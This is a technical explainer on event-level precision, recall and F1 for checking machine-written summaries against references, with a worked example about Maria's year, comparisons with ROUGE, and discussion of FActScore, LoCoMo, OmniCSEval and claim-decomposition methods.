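# Event-level precision, recall and F1 for checking generated summaries against a reference

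## What event-level precision, recall and F1 measure

Event-level scoring checks a machine-written summary against a reference, which is a summary or list of events that people have written or approved. A scorer breaks both texts into single events and decides which events appear in both. *Event precision* is the share of events in the generated summary that the reference supports. *Event recall* is the share of events in the reference that the generated summary expresses. *Event F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the lower number. A summary of a long conversation can make dozens of claims, some of them wrong, and leave out just as many, and a single overall grade doesn't show whether the problem was wrong claims or omissions.

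### The terms

The *source* is the full material being summarized, such as months of messages, a set of news articles or a film clip. The *reference* is the approved summary or event list used to check the generated summary. A statement can be true to the source and still be missing from the reference.

An *event* is one thing that happened, stated with its participants and, where known, its time and place. *Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (You, Touileb and colleagues, 2025) defines an event more tightly, by its type, its trigger (the word that expresses it), its arguments (the participants and attributes) and the role of each argument. In a news sentence about the arrest of more than 450 people, the trigger is "arrested" and the people arrested are an argument with the role of victim. Most scorers instead write each event as a short plain sentence.

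An *atomic fact* is a short statement carrying one piece of information, as defined in *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It may describe an event ("Maria moved to Leeds") or a lasting property ("Maria likes Leeds"). *Decomposition* is the step that splits a text into events or atomic facts.

A *match* is a decision that an event in one text is also expressed in the other. The *judge*, now usually a language model, makes this decision. Many judges test for *entailment*, where a text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. One sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. For example, "Maria moved to Leeds in June for a new job" entails "Maria moved to Leeds", but the shorter sentence entails nothing about June or a job. Language-processing research often uses a looser standard and counts a statement as entailed if an ordinary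 reader of the text would think it most likely true.

### A worked example

Suppose the source is a long series of messages between Maria and a friend. People wrote a reference with five events from these messages, and a model wrote a summary with six.

| Reference event | Generated event | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Maria adopted a dog in March | G1: she took in a dog in March | yes |
| R2: she lost her job on 10 April | G2: she was made redundant in April | yes |
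| R3: she began a pottery course in May | G3: she started a pottery course in May | yes |
| R4: she moved to Leeds in June because she had found work there | G5: she moved to Leeds in June for a new job | yes |
| R5: her dog fell ill in July | – | no |
| – | G4: she won a baking prize | no |
| – | G6: she likes Leeds | no |

Getting from two texts to a score takes three steps: split, match and count.

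Summaries are usually written as prose, so the first step is to split them. For example, "In June she moved to Leeds for a new job, and she likes the city" becomes G5 and G6. Strictly speaking, G6 is an atomic fact rather than an event, because liking a city doesn't happen at a particular time, but the splitter kept it here.

The judge then looks for matches. G1 and G3 differ from the reference only in a verb. G2 is harder to match because redundancy is only one way of losing a job and G2 omits the exact day. A lenient judge accepts G2 as a match for R2 because both sentences describe the same event, and so finds four matching pairs. A strict judge might reject that pair, which would lower the scores even though the summary hasn't changed.

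Counting is then simple arithmetic:

event precision = generated events with a match ÷ all generated events = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

event recall = reference events with a match ÷ all reference events = 4/5 = 0.80

event F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 8/11 ≈ 0.73

The same calculations can also be written in classification terms. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of one-sided conversations, uses a model to list the concrete details in two summaries and count true positives (details in both), false positives (details only in the generated summary) and false negatives (details only in the complete summary). For Maria, these counts are 4, 2 and 1, so precision is 4/(4 + 2) and recall is 4/(4 + 1), as before.

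That version uses only one count of matches, which works as long as events match one to one. But in *M³FinMeeting* (2025), a dataset of financial meetings, one part of one summary can correspond to several parts of the other. Its formulas therefore count the matched parts in each summary separately, and the two counts can differ.

The harmonic mean matters most when precision and recall are far apart. A model that wrote only G1 would have a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/5. Their ordinary average is 0.60, which is high for a summary that omits four of the five reference events, while F1 is 0.33.

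### What each number reveals

Two generated events match no reference event, and each lowers precision by the same amount. G4, the baking prize, is invented, while G6 is accurate to the source but missing from the reference. Deleting either one would raise precision to 4/5 and F1 to 0.80.

R5, the sick dog, is what lowers recall. If the model had added it, recall would have been 5/5, precision 5/7 and F1 0.83.

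A scorer has to check the source to tell G4 from G6. *Faithfulness* is the share of facts in the generated summary that the source supports, whether or not the reference mentions them. If the source supports the four matched events and G6, Maria's summary has a faithfulness of 5/6, or 0.83, compared with a precision of 0.67.

The gap can be a good deal wider in real data. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, trained a language model to write meeting minutes and had another model judge the facts in them. On a set of staged design meetings, the transcript supported 89% of the facts that one version of the model wrote. Only 48% counted as relevant when the judge held them against the reference minutes. By the judge's labels, then, at least two facts in five were in the position of G6: they came from the meeting, and the reference writers had not thought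 them worth including. (The judge erred towards accepting facts, so Sood and colleagues read its scores as upper bounds.)

The order reverses on European Parliament debates, where the same system scored 42% against the transcript and 47% against the reference. Some facts must have counted as correct against the reference even though the judge found no support for them in the transcript. The fault may lie with the minutes, the transcripts or the judge, but in any case precision against a reference is clearly not a safe substitute for faithfulness.

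The rates of omission and invention can also change independently. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise telephone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian that had been transcribed and translated by error-prone machine systems, then scored the summaries against accurate English versions of the conversations. Faithfulness stayed above 90%, but coverage, their measure of how many of a conversation's important facts reach the summary, fell by nearly half. The errors led GPT-4o to write vaguer summaries, which contained little that was false but were much less informative.

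Each score is computed from a list of facts, so a reader can also look up which facts failed. Sung and colleagues' system shows its users which summary facts lack support and which conversation facts are missing from the summary. For Maria, the list would show G4 and G6 as unsupported and R5 as missing. This would help someone repair the summary more than the score of 0.73 would.

### Why counting shared words fails

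The older way to compare a summary with a reference is by their words. ROUGE, the best-known family of such scores, counts the words or word sequences that the two texts share. Its simplest member, ROUGE-1, counts shared single words. Dividing that count by the number of words in the generated summary gives precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall. ROUGE therefore also has precision, recall and F1, but calculates them over words instead of events.

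ROUGE gives every word the same weight, although one small word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate this with "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and a second sentence that differs only by a "not" after "am". The sentences contradict each other, but all seven words of the first occur in the second, so their ROUGE-1 F1 is 14/15, or 0.93. R2 and G2 from the example describe the same event but share only "she" and "April", so their ROUGE-1 F1 is 4/13, or 0.31. An event-level judge would reject the Vancouver pair and, if lenient, accept R2 and G2.

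*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern for answers about the Apollo 11 mission, where a factually wrong answer that repeats the expected phrases would outscore a correct one that says "main goal" instead of "primary purpose".

In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) measured how much such cases affect the scores of whole summaries. They used summaries from a 2008 evaluation campaign in which experts had marked units of meaning by hand, using the Pyramid method. On average, only 25% of a summary's ROUGE-1 score came from words that belonged to the same unit of meaning in both the summary and the reference. That estimate is generous, because where words could be paired in several ways, Deutsch and Roth chose the most favourable pairing. For BERTScore,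 which compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, the figure was 15%.

They also sorted the matching words by kind. Function words such as "the" and "on" accounted for 55% of the ROUGE-1 score, while verbs that matched together with their subject or object accounted for 2%. The 2% figure understates how much meaning the texts share, because a pair doesn't match if one text has "ran" and the other "sprinted". Still, both analyses support their conclusion that a high ROUGE score mostly means that two summaries are about the same topic.

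The choice of metric can also change which system ranks first. You et al. compared six language models' summaries of 33 Norwegian news articles. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct ranked first on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, but fifth on how well its events matched those in human summaries. Normistral-11b-warm ranked fourth on ROUGE-L but first on event overlap, scoring 64.9 to Mistral-Nemo's 34.6.

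Some of that gap comes from length, because the overlap score averages recall figures and Normistral's summaries contained 90 events, compared with 49 in Mistral-Nemo's. Normistral still has a much higher F1 (76.8 to 53.2 when only the event type has to match). But the test is small, and matching on type alone is crude, because two reports of different arrests would count as agreeing.

*Query-Focused Event Summarization* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar reversal on a larger collection of news summaries. The system Topic_TLS scored higher than FG-RAG on ROUGE-1 (29.98 to 27.13) but much lower on event F1 (3.56 to 10.71).

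Studies that count events or facts often still report ROUGE as well, because it takes little compute, needs no judge, and gives repeatable results.

### Where researchers use the scores

Event-level scoring suits long conversations because what matters in them is spread over many sessions. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024) compares a model's summary of months of dialogue with a list of events in the speakers' lives, much as in the Maria example. Event-level scoring also suits news, since articles and timelines mostly report events. In meetings, the units are more often decisions, figures and opinions, so scorers tend to count atomic facts instead. For video, *Tarsier* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2024) introduces AutoDQ, which checks a model's description of a short clip against a human one, event by event.

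The names of the scores vary from field to field. Sood and colleagues use "completeness" for recall against a reference and "conciseness" for something close to precision against a reference. The "coverage" of Sung and colleagues is also a kind of recall, but its facts come directly from the source. A language model picks out the 20 most important facts in a conversation and repeats the selection five times. The scorer then checks the combined list, which no person has approved, against the summary. A coverage of 60% therefore doesn't mean the same thing as an event recall of 60%, even for the same summary.

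## FActScore and its use against a reference

Event-level scoring took its basic steps from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 for checking biographies written by language models. FActScore splits a biography into atomic facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports, so it measures precision but not recall, and it uses no reference summary. Researchers who later applied it to summaries added recall and a reference summary. Precision then meant the share of facts in the generated summary that the reference supports.

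### How FActScore checks a biography

The evaluator chooses a person with a Wikipedia page and asks a model to write that person's biography. Min and colleagues chose 183 people from several parts of the world, some famous and some obscure.

The second step splits the biography into atomic facts. One generated sentence, which named three television shows Ylona Garcia had appeared in, yielded eight facts, including "She has appeared in ASAP" and "ASAP is a TV show". Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

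Annotators then look up each fact in Wikipedia. In the Garcia sentence, they found support for four facts but not for two others, her appearances in the second and third shows. They labelled the last two facts irrelevant because these only described those two shows. The sentence therefore contributes four supported facts out of eight.

For a biography y and a knowledge source C, here Wikipedia, the calculation is:

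f(y) = facts in y that C supports ÷ all facts in y

FActScore of a model = average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answers

FActScore keeps irrelevant facts in its denominator. For PerplexityAI, a system with web search, annotators marked 64.9% of the material as supported, 11.1% as unsupported and 14.8% as irrelevant. Refusals to answer made up the rest. The published score of 71.5% is 64.9 ÷ (64.9 + 11.1 + 14.8). Without the irrelevant facts, it would have been about 85%.

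The formula also gives every fact the same weight, so "She became queen" counts as much as "ASAP is a TV show". The formula assumes that Wikipedia doesn't contradict itself and that nobody could reasonably dispute whether it supports a fact. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they meet these conditions better than opinion or analysis would.

In the human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These results are for systems from early 2023 and don't show how current ones perform. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in a biography than at its start.

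Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a search component fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a judge model receives the passages and a fact, followed by the question "True or False?". One version uses ChatGPT as the judge. Another uses a small LLaMA model and adds a second test, which hides the words of the fact one at a time and estimates how likely each is, given the text of Wikipedia. This version accepts a fact only if it passes both tests.

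The paper reports an error of under 2% for the automatic score, but both of these versions exceeded that on at least one system. The ChatGPT version differed from the human scores by 5.1 points for InstructGPT, 6.8 for ChatGPT and 0.8 for PerplexityAI. The LLaMA version differed by 1.4, 0.4 and 9.9 points. Both versions ranked the three systems correctly.

The same holds on a larger scale. The ChatGPT version gave GPT-4's biographies of 500 other people a score of 73.1%, and the LLaMA version gave them 59.9%. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with openly available models and got 50.1% for GPT-4, yet its scores for ten models correlated at over 0.99 with those of both original versions. FActScore is evidently much better at ranking models than at measuring each model's accuracy, and two scores are comparable only if the same splitter and judge produced them.

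### Stand-ins for recall

A model can raise its FActScore by leaving out claims it is likely to get wrong. It can also raise the score by refusing some prompts, because the average covers only those it answers. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Their results for 2023 models show how much the score can hide. On the ChatGPT version, Alpaca 7B scored 39.7% and Vicuna 7B 38.9%, which looks like a tie. But Alpaca wrote 17.4 facts per biography and Vicuna 45.6. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 supported facts for Alpaca and 18 for Vicuna, along with 10 and 28 unsupported ones. (Alpaca did answer every prompt, while Vicuna declined 9% of them.)

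To calculate recall, an evaluator needs a list of the facts the biography should contain. A Wikipedia article can't serve as that list because a short biography shouldn't have to repeat the whole article. Min and colleagues left recall to later work and advised researchers to report the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

The paper's formula has no length penalty, but the software that Min (2023) released applies one by default. If a biography's number of facts, n, is below a threshold γ, normally 10, the software multiplies its score by e^(1 − γ/n). A biography with five facts, all supported, then scores 0.37 instead of 1. The threshold corresponds to about two sentences, and users can switch the penalty off by setting γ to 0. The penalty affects little besides one-line answers. It would not apply to most of Alpaca's biographies, which average 17 facts.

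SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, goes a step further and sets a target number of facts, K. It checks facts through web searches. If S is the number of supported facts in an answer, then:

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = harmonic mean of precision and recall at K

VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also uses a target number, but extracts only claims that a search could verify, so it doesn't count opinions or advice.

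The target K sets how many facts an answer should contain, but not which ones. In the worked example, the source supports five of the six facts in Maria's summary. With K = 5, the summary has a recall of 1 and an F1@5 of 0.91, even though it omits the dog's illness. Against the reference, its recall was 0.80 and its F1 was 0.73. With K = 10, its recall is 0.50 and its F1@10 is 0.63. Replacing Maria's move to Leeds with any other true detail would not change the scores at either K.

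There is also no obvious way to choose K. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (*Beyond Precision*, 2026) describe SAFE's target as the median number of claims that a group of models writes, and object that this depends on the models under test. If every model in the group becomes wordier, the target rises even though the question hasn't changed.

Their system instead builds a list of facts by retrieving documents for each question, extracting short factual statements and merging near-duplicates. A language model then rates how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. The highest-rated facts form the reference, and recall is the share of them that the answer covers. Recall is thus measured against particular facts again, although the list still depends on what the search returns.

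In the results for LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o-mini wrote 5.2. Gemini's extra claims came with slightly higher recall (44.4% against 42.6%) but precision ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

### LoCoMo's event graphs

When long conversations are between invented people, an evaluator can have a list of events from the start. Maharana and colleagues built the LoCoMo dataset this way, writing the characters' lives first and then generating the conversations from them. The dataset has ten conversations, with an average of 27 sessions and nearly 600 turns each.

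Language models play the two speakers in each conversation. A model receives a description of a speaker's personality and writes an *event graph*, a list of up to 25 events over 6 to 12 months. Each event has a short description, a date, an identifier and a field naming the earlier events that caused it. The model starts with three independent events, then adds more in batches of three. Each new event is caused by one or more events already in the list. In the instructions' example, starting a vegetable garden leads to harvesting tomatoes.

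Before each session, the speakers receive the events that have happened to them since the last one and talk with these in mind. Human annotators then edited nearly 15% of the turns, mostly to remove contradictions. They also deleted events from the graph if the conversation never mentioned them. Without that step, even a perfect summary would have missed some of the reference events. After editing, a conversation had 35.8 reference events on average.

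In the event summarisation task, a model reads the conversation and summarises what happened in the speakers' lives over a given period. It reads the sessions in order, updates its summary after each, and is given one worked example to steer it towards significant events. The scorer splits both the summary and the graph into atomic facts and calculates precision, recall and F1 over them. This makes FActScore a two-way comparison and replaces Wikipedia with the graph as the reference.

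These were the results in 2024:

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2 | 21.6 | 51.9 | 46.5 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 37.6 | 21.1 | 46.7 | 42.1 | 44.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 | 21.3 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 36.7 | 19.2 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 16.4 | 33.5 | 31.2 | 32.3 |

Word-overlap scores again differ from F1. Llama-3-70B trails GPT-4-turbo by 2.4 points on ROUGE-L but by 11.1 on F1. ROUGE-L scores span a narrower range, but the relative gap is also about twice as large on F1 (23% against 11%). Llama-3-70B scores higher than Claude 3 Sonnet on ROUGE-1 but more than five points lower on F1.

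The figures come from a single run per model on ten conversations, so small differences such as the one between Gemini and Claude mean little. The score of 48.9 is also hard to judge, because Maharana and colleagues describe a wide gap between the best model and the upper bound but report no human score for this task. For LoCoMo's question-answering task, they report 87.9 for humans and 51.6 for GPT-4-turbo.

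They also read the summaries and found five kinds of error:

- The model leaves information out because it fails to connect events across a long conversation in time or by cause.
- It adds details that the conversation doesn't contain, or that belong to another event in the same session.
- It misreads humour or sarcasm.
- It attributes something to the wrong speaker.
- It treats an unimportant exchange as a significant event.

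Omissions lower recall, while added details and misread jokes lower precision. Naming the wrong speaker can lower both, because it adds a false fact and may leave out a true one. A summary can also lose precision by including an unimportant exchange, even if it describes the exchange accurately.

The first kind of error concerns time and cause, which the score may not capture very well. The graph stores dates and causes in separate fields, so they affect the score only if someone writes them into the text before the splitting step. Maharana and colleagues don't say whether they did this. They also don't explain how the scorer matched facts between the two texts, beyond naming the default FActScore package.

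That package's splitting code compares the dates and numbers in each fact with those in the original sentence, and normally discards a fact that contains a new date or number. But it doesn't require a date to stay in the same fact as its event, so "Maria adopted a dog in March" could become one fact about a dog and another about March. The package was also designed to check a text against a collection of passages and return a precision score, so computing recall requires either a second run with the texts exchanged or additional code. Anyone who wants to reproduce the LoCoMo figures would have to settle these details first.

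More recent models would probably do much better than those in the table, but work on conversational memory often uses LoCoMo's questions rather than its event task. *AMA* (2026) describes the event task but tests its system on 1,540 of the questions. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses a question set of the same size. Good results on the questions don't establish that a system can summarise events, because a question already indicates what to look for, whereas a summariser has to work out what matters.

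### When a reference replaces the source

FActScore and the LoCoMo score both report a share of supported facts, but an unsupported fact is stronger evidence of an error in FActScore. It checks facts against a full Wikipedia article, so there is a fair chance that an unsupported statement about someone's career is false. The LoCoMo score checks them against a list of events, and when a list of 36 events is the reference for a conversation of nearly 600 turns, an unsupported statement may well be true.

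The statement that Maria likes Leeds (G6) is such a case, so her summary scored 5/6 against the source but only 4/6 against the reference. A developer trying to raise the reference score would have as much reason to delete that true statement as to delete the invented baking prize.

Wikipedia has gaps too, but Min and colleagues found them to be small. They searched the rest of the web for 30 unsupported facts that ChatGPT had written about little-known people, and found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. A reference summary has far more gaps because its writers deliberately include only what they think is important.

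LoCoMo's construction adds to the problem. The conversation was generated from the graph, but the speakers could add jokes, photographs and minor events. Annotators were told to delete graph events missing from the conversation, but weren't asked to add events that occur only in the conversation. The deletions keep a summary from losing recall for omitting events that never came up, but it can still lose precision for including a conversation event that the graph lacks. Some of the 48% of GPT-4-turbo's facts that were scored as wrong were presumably true, though we can't tell how many from the published scores.

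It helps to separate facts that the evidence contradicts from facts it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them, with errors such as a wrong year or an award for the wrong period. For another seven, the relevant article didn't mention something it would have been expected to include.

Jafari and colleagues label these cases separately, and in all three of their datasets the unmentioned claims outnumber the contradicted ones. Their precision figures for biographies are also very low, at 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, whereas FActScore's two automatic versions gave the older ChatGPT 60% to 72%. It is more likely that their search returned less evidence than a full Wikipedia article, so that many true claims had no support, than that the newer model is so much worse at writing biographies.

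A reference is still useful because it shows which events matter, which the source alone can't do. If a scorer checked only for support in the source, a summary of Maria's year that accurately listed what she ate for breakfast would score well. The difficulty comes from using one precision score to detect both false statements and unimportant ones.

### Completeness, conciseness and faithfulness

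The obvious remedy is to check importance and truth separately. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with three scores, which they applied to 28 models. Their benchmark, OmniCSEval, has 1,800 conversations of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), taken from 13 existing datasets. The conversations include short chats, customer service, medical consultations, meetings and film scripts.

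The reference for each conversation is a list of *key facts*, 15.4 on average. Gemini 3 Pro extracts them from the conversation, then reviews the list and rejects facts that aren't essential. The remaining facts go straight into the reference. Two human experts look at each rejected fact and restore it only if both consider it important.

A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, splits the summaries into atomic facts and acts as the judge. It makes two comparisons, one between the key facts and the sentences of the summary, and one between the summary's facts and the conversation. The scores are:

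completeness = key facts that the summary supports ÷ all key facts

conciseness = summary sentences matched to at least one key fact ÷ all summary sentences

faithfulness = summary facts that the conversation supports ÷ all summary facts

Completeness is the same as event recall, and faithfulness means the same as in the Maria example. Conciseness replaces event precision, but it counts sentences instead of facts, which can make a considerable difference.

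Suppose Maria's summary has five sentences. The first four cover G1 to G4, one each, and the fifth combines G5 and G6: "In June she moved to Leeds for a new job, and she likes the city". With the five reference events as key facts, completeness is 4/5. Conciseness is also 4/5, because only the sentence about the baking prize matches no key fact. Faithfulness is 5/6. G6 now lowers none of these scores, because it shares a sentence with a key fact. In its own sentence, it would lower conciseness to 4/6 and leave faithfulness unchanged.

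Counting sentences thus favours writers who pack minor details into sentences about major events, which is a weakness. The judge also selects only one sentence as the best evidence for each key fact, so a summary scores lower on conciseness if it repeats itself or spreads one fact over two sentences. This is at least partly intended, as Zhou and colleagues want the score to penalise repetition.

The next table gives results for six of the 28 models, all from 2024 or 2025, and for the human-written summaries that came with the original datasets.

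| Writer of the summaries | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 68.9 | 83.6 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.6, with reasoning | 61.7 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 59.8 | 76.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 76.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.6 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
| People | 39.1 | 65.4 | 81.6 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in faithfulness by only 0.1 points, which isn't statistically significant. A score like FActScore, which measures only whether statements are true to the source, would be practically the same for both, even though their completeness differs by 22 points. Across all 28 models, faithfulness ranges from 91.0 to 96.4 and completeness from 42.2 to 81.7, so the models differ mostly in how much they leave out.

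The three scores can also move in opposite directions. Models that reason at length before answering are usually more complete and concise than comparable models that don't, but no more faithful. With reasoning, Qwen3-235B gains nine points of completeness but loses 1.4 points of faithfulness. Its unsupported facts rise from 4.7 to 6.1 per hundred, an increase of almost a third. That trade-off might be unacceptable for some uses, such as summarising medical consultations, but a single F1 score wouldn't show it.

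Scores also vary with the kind of conversation. GPT-4o's summaries of everyday chats had a completeness of 74.1 and a faithfulness of 93.9. For meetings, which are long and contain a great deal that a summary can omit, completeness fell to 36.5 while faithfulness rose to 97.6.

The last row is the most surprising because the human summaries are worse by these measures than those of GPT-4.1-nano, which Zhou and colleagues call the weakest model in the study. For meetings, the human summaries contain only 15.1% of the key facts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many existing references are too sparse to serve as a standard for language models. If they are right, scoring a model against such a reference would penalise it for including important facts that the human writer left out.

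However, part of the human deficit comes from how the benchmark defines importance. Human experts restored 1,659 of the 27,631 key facts. The other 94% were included because Gemini 3 Pro had chosen them twice, and no person had to approve them. Completeness therefore measures agreement with one model's selections, and other language models may well select facts more like Gemini's than people do. The human writers also had different instructions. For many of the datasets, they had to write very short summaries, and those of everyday chats are only two or three sentences long.

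This objection doesn't apply to the human faithfulness score of 81.6, which doesn't depend on which facts are judged important. Some of the unsupported facts may be mistakes, while others may be reasonable inferences that the judge rejected or details the writer knew from elsewhere.

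## Splitting a text into events or atomic facts

A scorer has to decide where one event ends and the next begins, because a summary doesn't come divided into events. This decision sets the denominators of precision and recall. It also determines which statements the judge can accept or reject.

### Four kinds of unit

Maria's summary contains the sentence "In June she moved to Leeds for a new job, and she likes the city." Four kinds of splitter would split it roughly as follows.

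| Kind of unit | Output |
|---|---|
| One sentence as one event | "In June she moved to Leeds for a new job, and she likes the city" |
| Free-text events | "Maria moved to Leeds in June for a new job" |
| Typed events | TRANSPORT (trigger "moved"; person "she"; destination "Leeds"; time "June") and START-POSITION (trigger "job"; person "she") |
| Atomic facts | "Maria moved to Leeds", "Maria moved in June", "Maria moved for a new job", "Maria likes Leeds" |

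Treating each sentence as one event takes little effort and can't add or lose any words. It suits a reference that people wrote as a list with one event per line, like R1 to R5, but is less suited to prose. For example, the reference supports only part of the Leeds sentence, so the judge must either accept a claim about Maria's feelings that the reference lacks or reject a move that it contains. Models often accept such sentences. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model treats a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepts it on evidence for only some of them.

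For free-text events, a language model lists what happened in the text, with one short sentence per event. It can leave out statements that aren't events, such as "she likes the city", and combine sentences about the same event. But no rule sets how much belongs in one event, so one model might list a move and a new job as a single event while another lists them separately.

Typed events remove some of that freedom. The scorer uses a fixed list of event types, each with its own roles, and an extraction program looks for words that signal a type and fills in the roles. A program can then compare the results without a language model as judge. But the extraction program misses any event outside the list. You et al. use a list of 34 types designed for news, 21 of which appeared in the summaries they studied. None of the 21 fits a pottery course or a sick dog, so the program would probably miss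 R3 and R5 in Maria's reference, and a summary could then omit both without losing recall.

Atomic facts cover everything in a text, including lasting properties, but they have no obvious smallest size. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) adopted the philosopher Bertrand Russell's definition of an atomic fact as a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. They split 21 sentences by hand using this definition and gave them to a language model as examples. The model still didn't split every sentence completely. One test sentence reported that Alfred Hitchcock died on 29 April 1980 in Bel-Air, California, and no splitting method in the study produced the fact that he died without the date or the place attached.

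### Event overlap in Norwegian news

You and colleagues' metric is a full example of scoring with typed events. An extraction program called NorEventGen goes through the news article, the human summaries and the machine summary sentence by sentence, and lists the events in each. The scorer then compares two lists at three levels:

- **Event type:** both lists contain an event of the same type, such as ARREST-JAIL.
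- **Argument role:** the type agrees, and both lists fill the same role for it, such as VICTIM.
- **Argument:** the type and role agree, and so do the words that fill the role.

The scorer ignores the trigger word because summary writers rephrase it too freely. The words that fill a role can vary too, so it compares them with BERTScore and counts a similarity above 0.7 as a match. You et al. call this threshold a heuristic that needs further testing.

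In one of their examples, a human summary reports that Tommy Sharif secured the "Diamond", the top of the historic Holmenkollen Tower, before an online auction ended at 4:30 p.m. on Sunday. The machine summary reports Sharif's winning bid for the "Diamond" when the auction ended on Sunday. Both describe a TRANSFER-OWNERSHIP event, so they agree at the first level. They can also agree at the second level, which compares roles, because both mention a buyer, an object and a time. At the third level, agreement depends on whether "Sunday" is similar enough to "4:30 p.m. on Sunday" and whether the short description of the object is similar enough to the long one.

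Each of the three levels has its own precision, recall and F1. The final score is the average recall across the levels when summaries are compared with human summaries, and the average precision when they are compared with the article. For Normistral-11b-warm, the score against human summaries is (84.6 + 63.9 + 46.1) ÷ 3 = 64.9.

| Model | Type recall | Role recall | Argument recall | Overlap with human summaries | Overlap with article |
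|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normistral-11b-warm | 84.6 | 63.9 | 46.1 | 64.9 | 89.9 |
| Normistral-7b-warm-instruct | 79.2 | 62.6 | 46.5 | 62.8 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.9 | 48.0 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.3 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 88.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.9 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.6 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 44.6 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 32.3 | 83.7 |

Recall falls at every level. The best model covers 85% of the event types in the human summaries but fewer than half of the arguments, so it mostly reports the same kinds of event with different details, or with details whose wording gets a BERTScore below 0.7.

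The ranking depends heavily on the choice to average recall. If we average the published precision figures instead, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes first with 63.6, while Normistral-11b-warm drops to fifth and the smaller Normistral to last. Averaging F1 keeps the published order but cuts Normistral-11b-warm's lead over Mistral-Nemo from 30 points to 17.

The extraction program also affects the ranking. Human annotators marked 423 events in the articles, whereas NorEventGen found 506. When You and colleagues compared the summaries with the annotators' events instead, every score fell, and Normistral-11b-warm dropped from first place to fifth. This may be partly because a program tends to make the same mistakes in an article and its summary, and shared mistakes count as agreement. The human summaries scored 81.2 against the program's events, below all six models, and only 67.6 against the annotators'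 events. Their low ranking probably doesn't mean that people invent more events than small language models do.

### What a good split needs

Wanner and colleagues illustrate good and bad splits with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". A full split has four facts: he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher and a food critic. Babbage was actually an English mathematician who also wrote on philosophy, so two of the four facts are true and the sentence scores 2/4.

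A good split separates all of the sentence's claims and adds none. If the splitter keeps only "Babbage was a mathematician", the score is 1/1, because the rest of the sentence was dropped, including its errors. If it leaves claims joined, as in "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", a strict judge rejects both and the score is 0/2. A splitter can also add a claim that wasn't in the sentence. One of Wanner and colleagues' bad splits includes the claim that Babbage was an engineer. He did design machines, so adding that claim to the full split would raise the score to 3/5.

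A good split also contains no duplicates, because every repetition gives a fact extra weight. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that names a football club Ronaldo played for and two trophies he won there. A splitter may attach the club to each trophy, counting it twice and turning three pieces of information into four units. If the club were wrong, the sentence would score 2/4 instead of 2/3.

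Splitting a sentence can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) split a sentence about Albert Einstein at the word "and". The first fact is that Einstein published the theory of special relativity in 1905, and the second is that "he" received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Their system checks whether every name, date and number in the sentence appears somewhere in the list of facts. This split passes because Einstein's name is in the first fact, but a judge who receives only the second fact can't tell who "he" is. A second check examines each fact alone and replaces the pronoun with the name.

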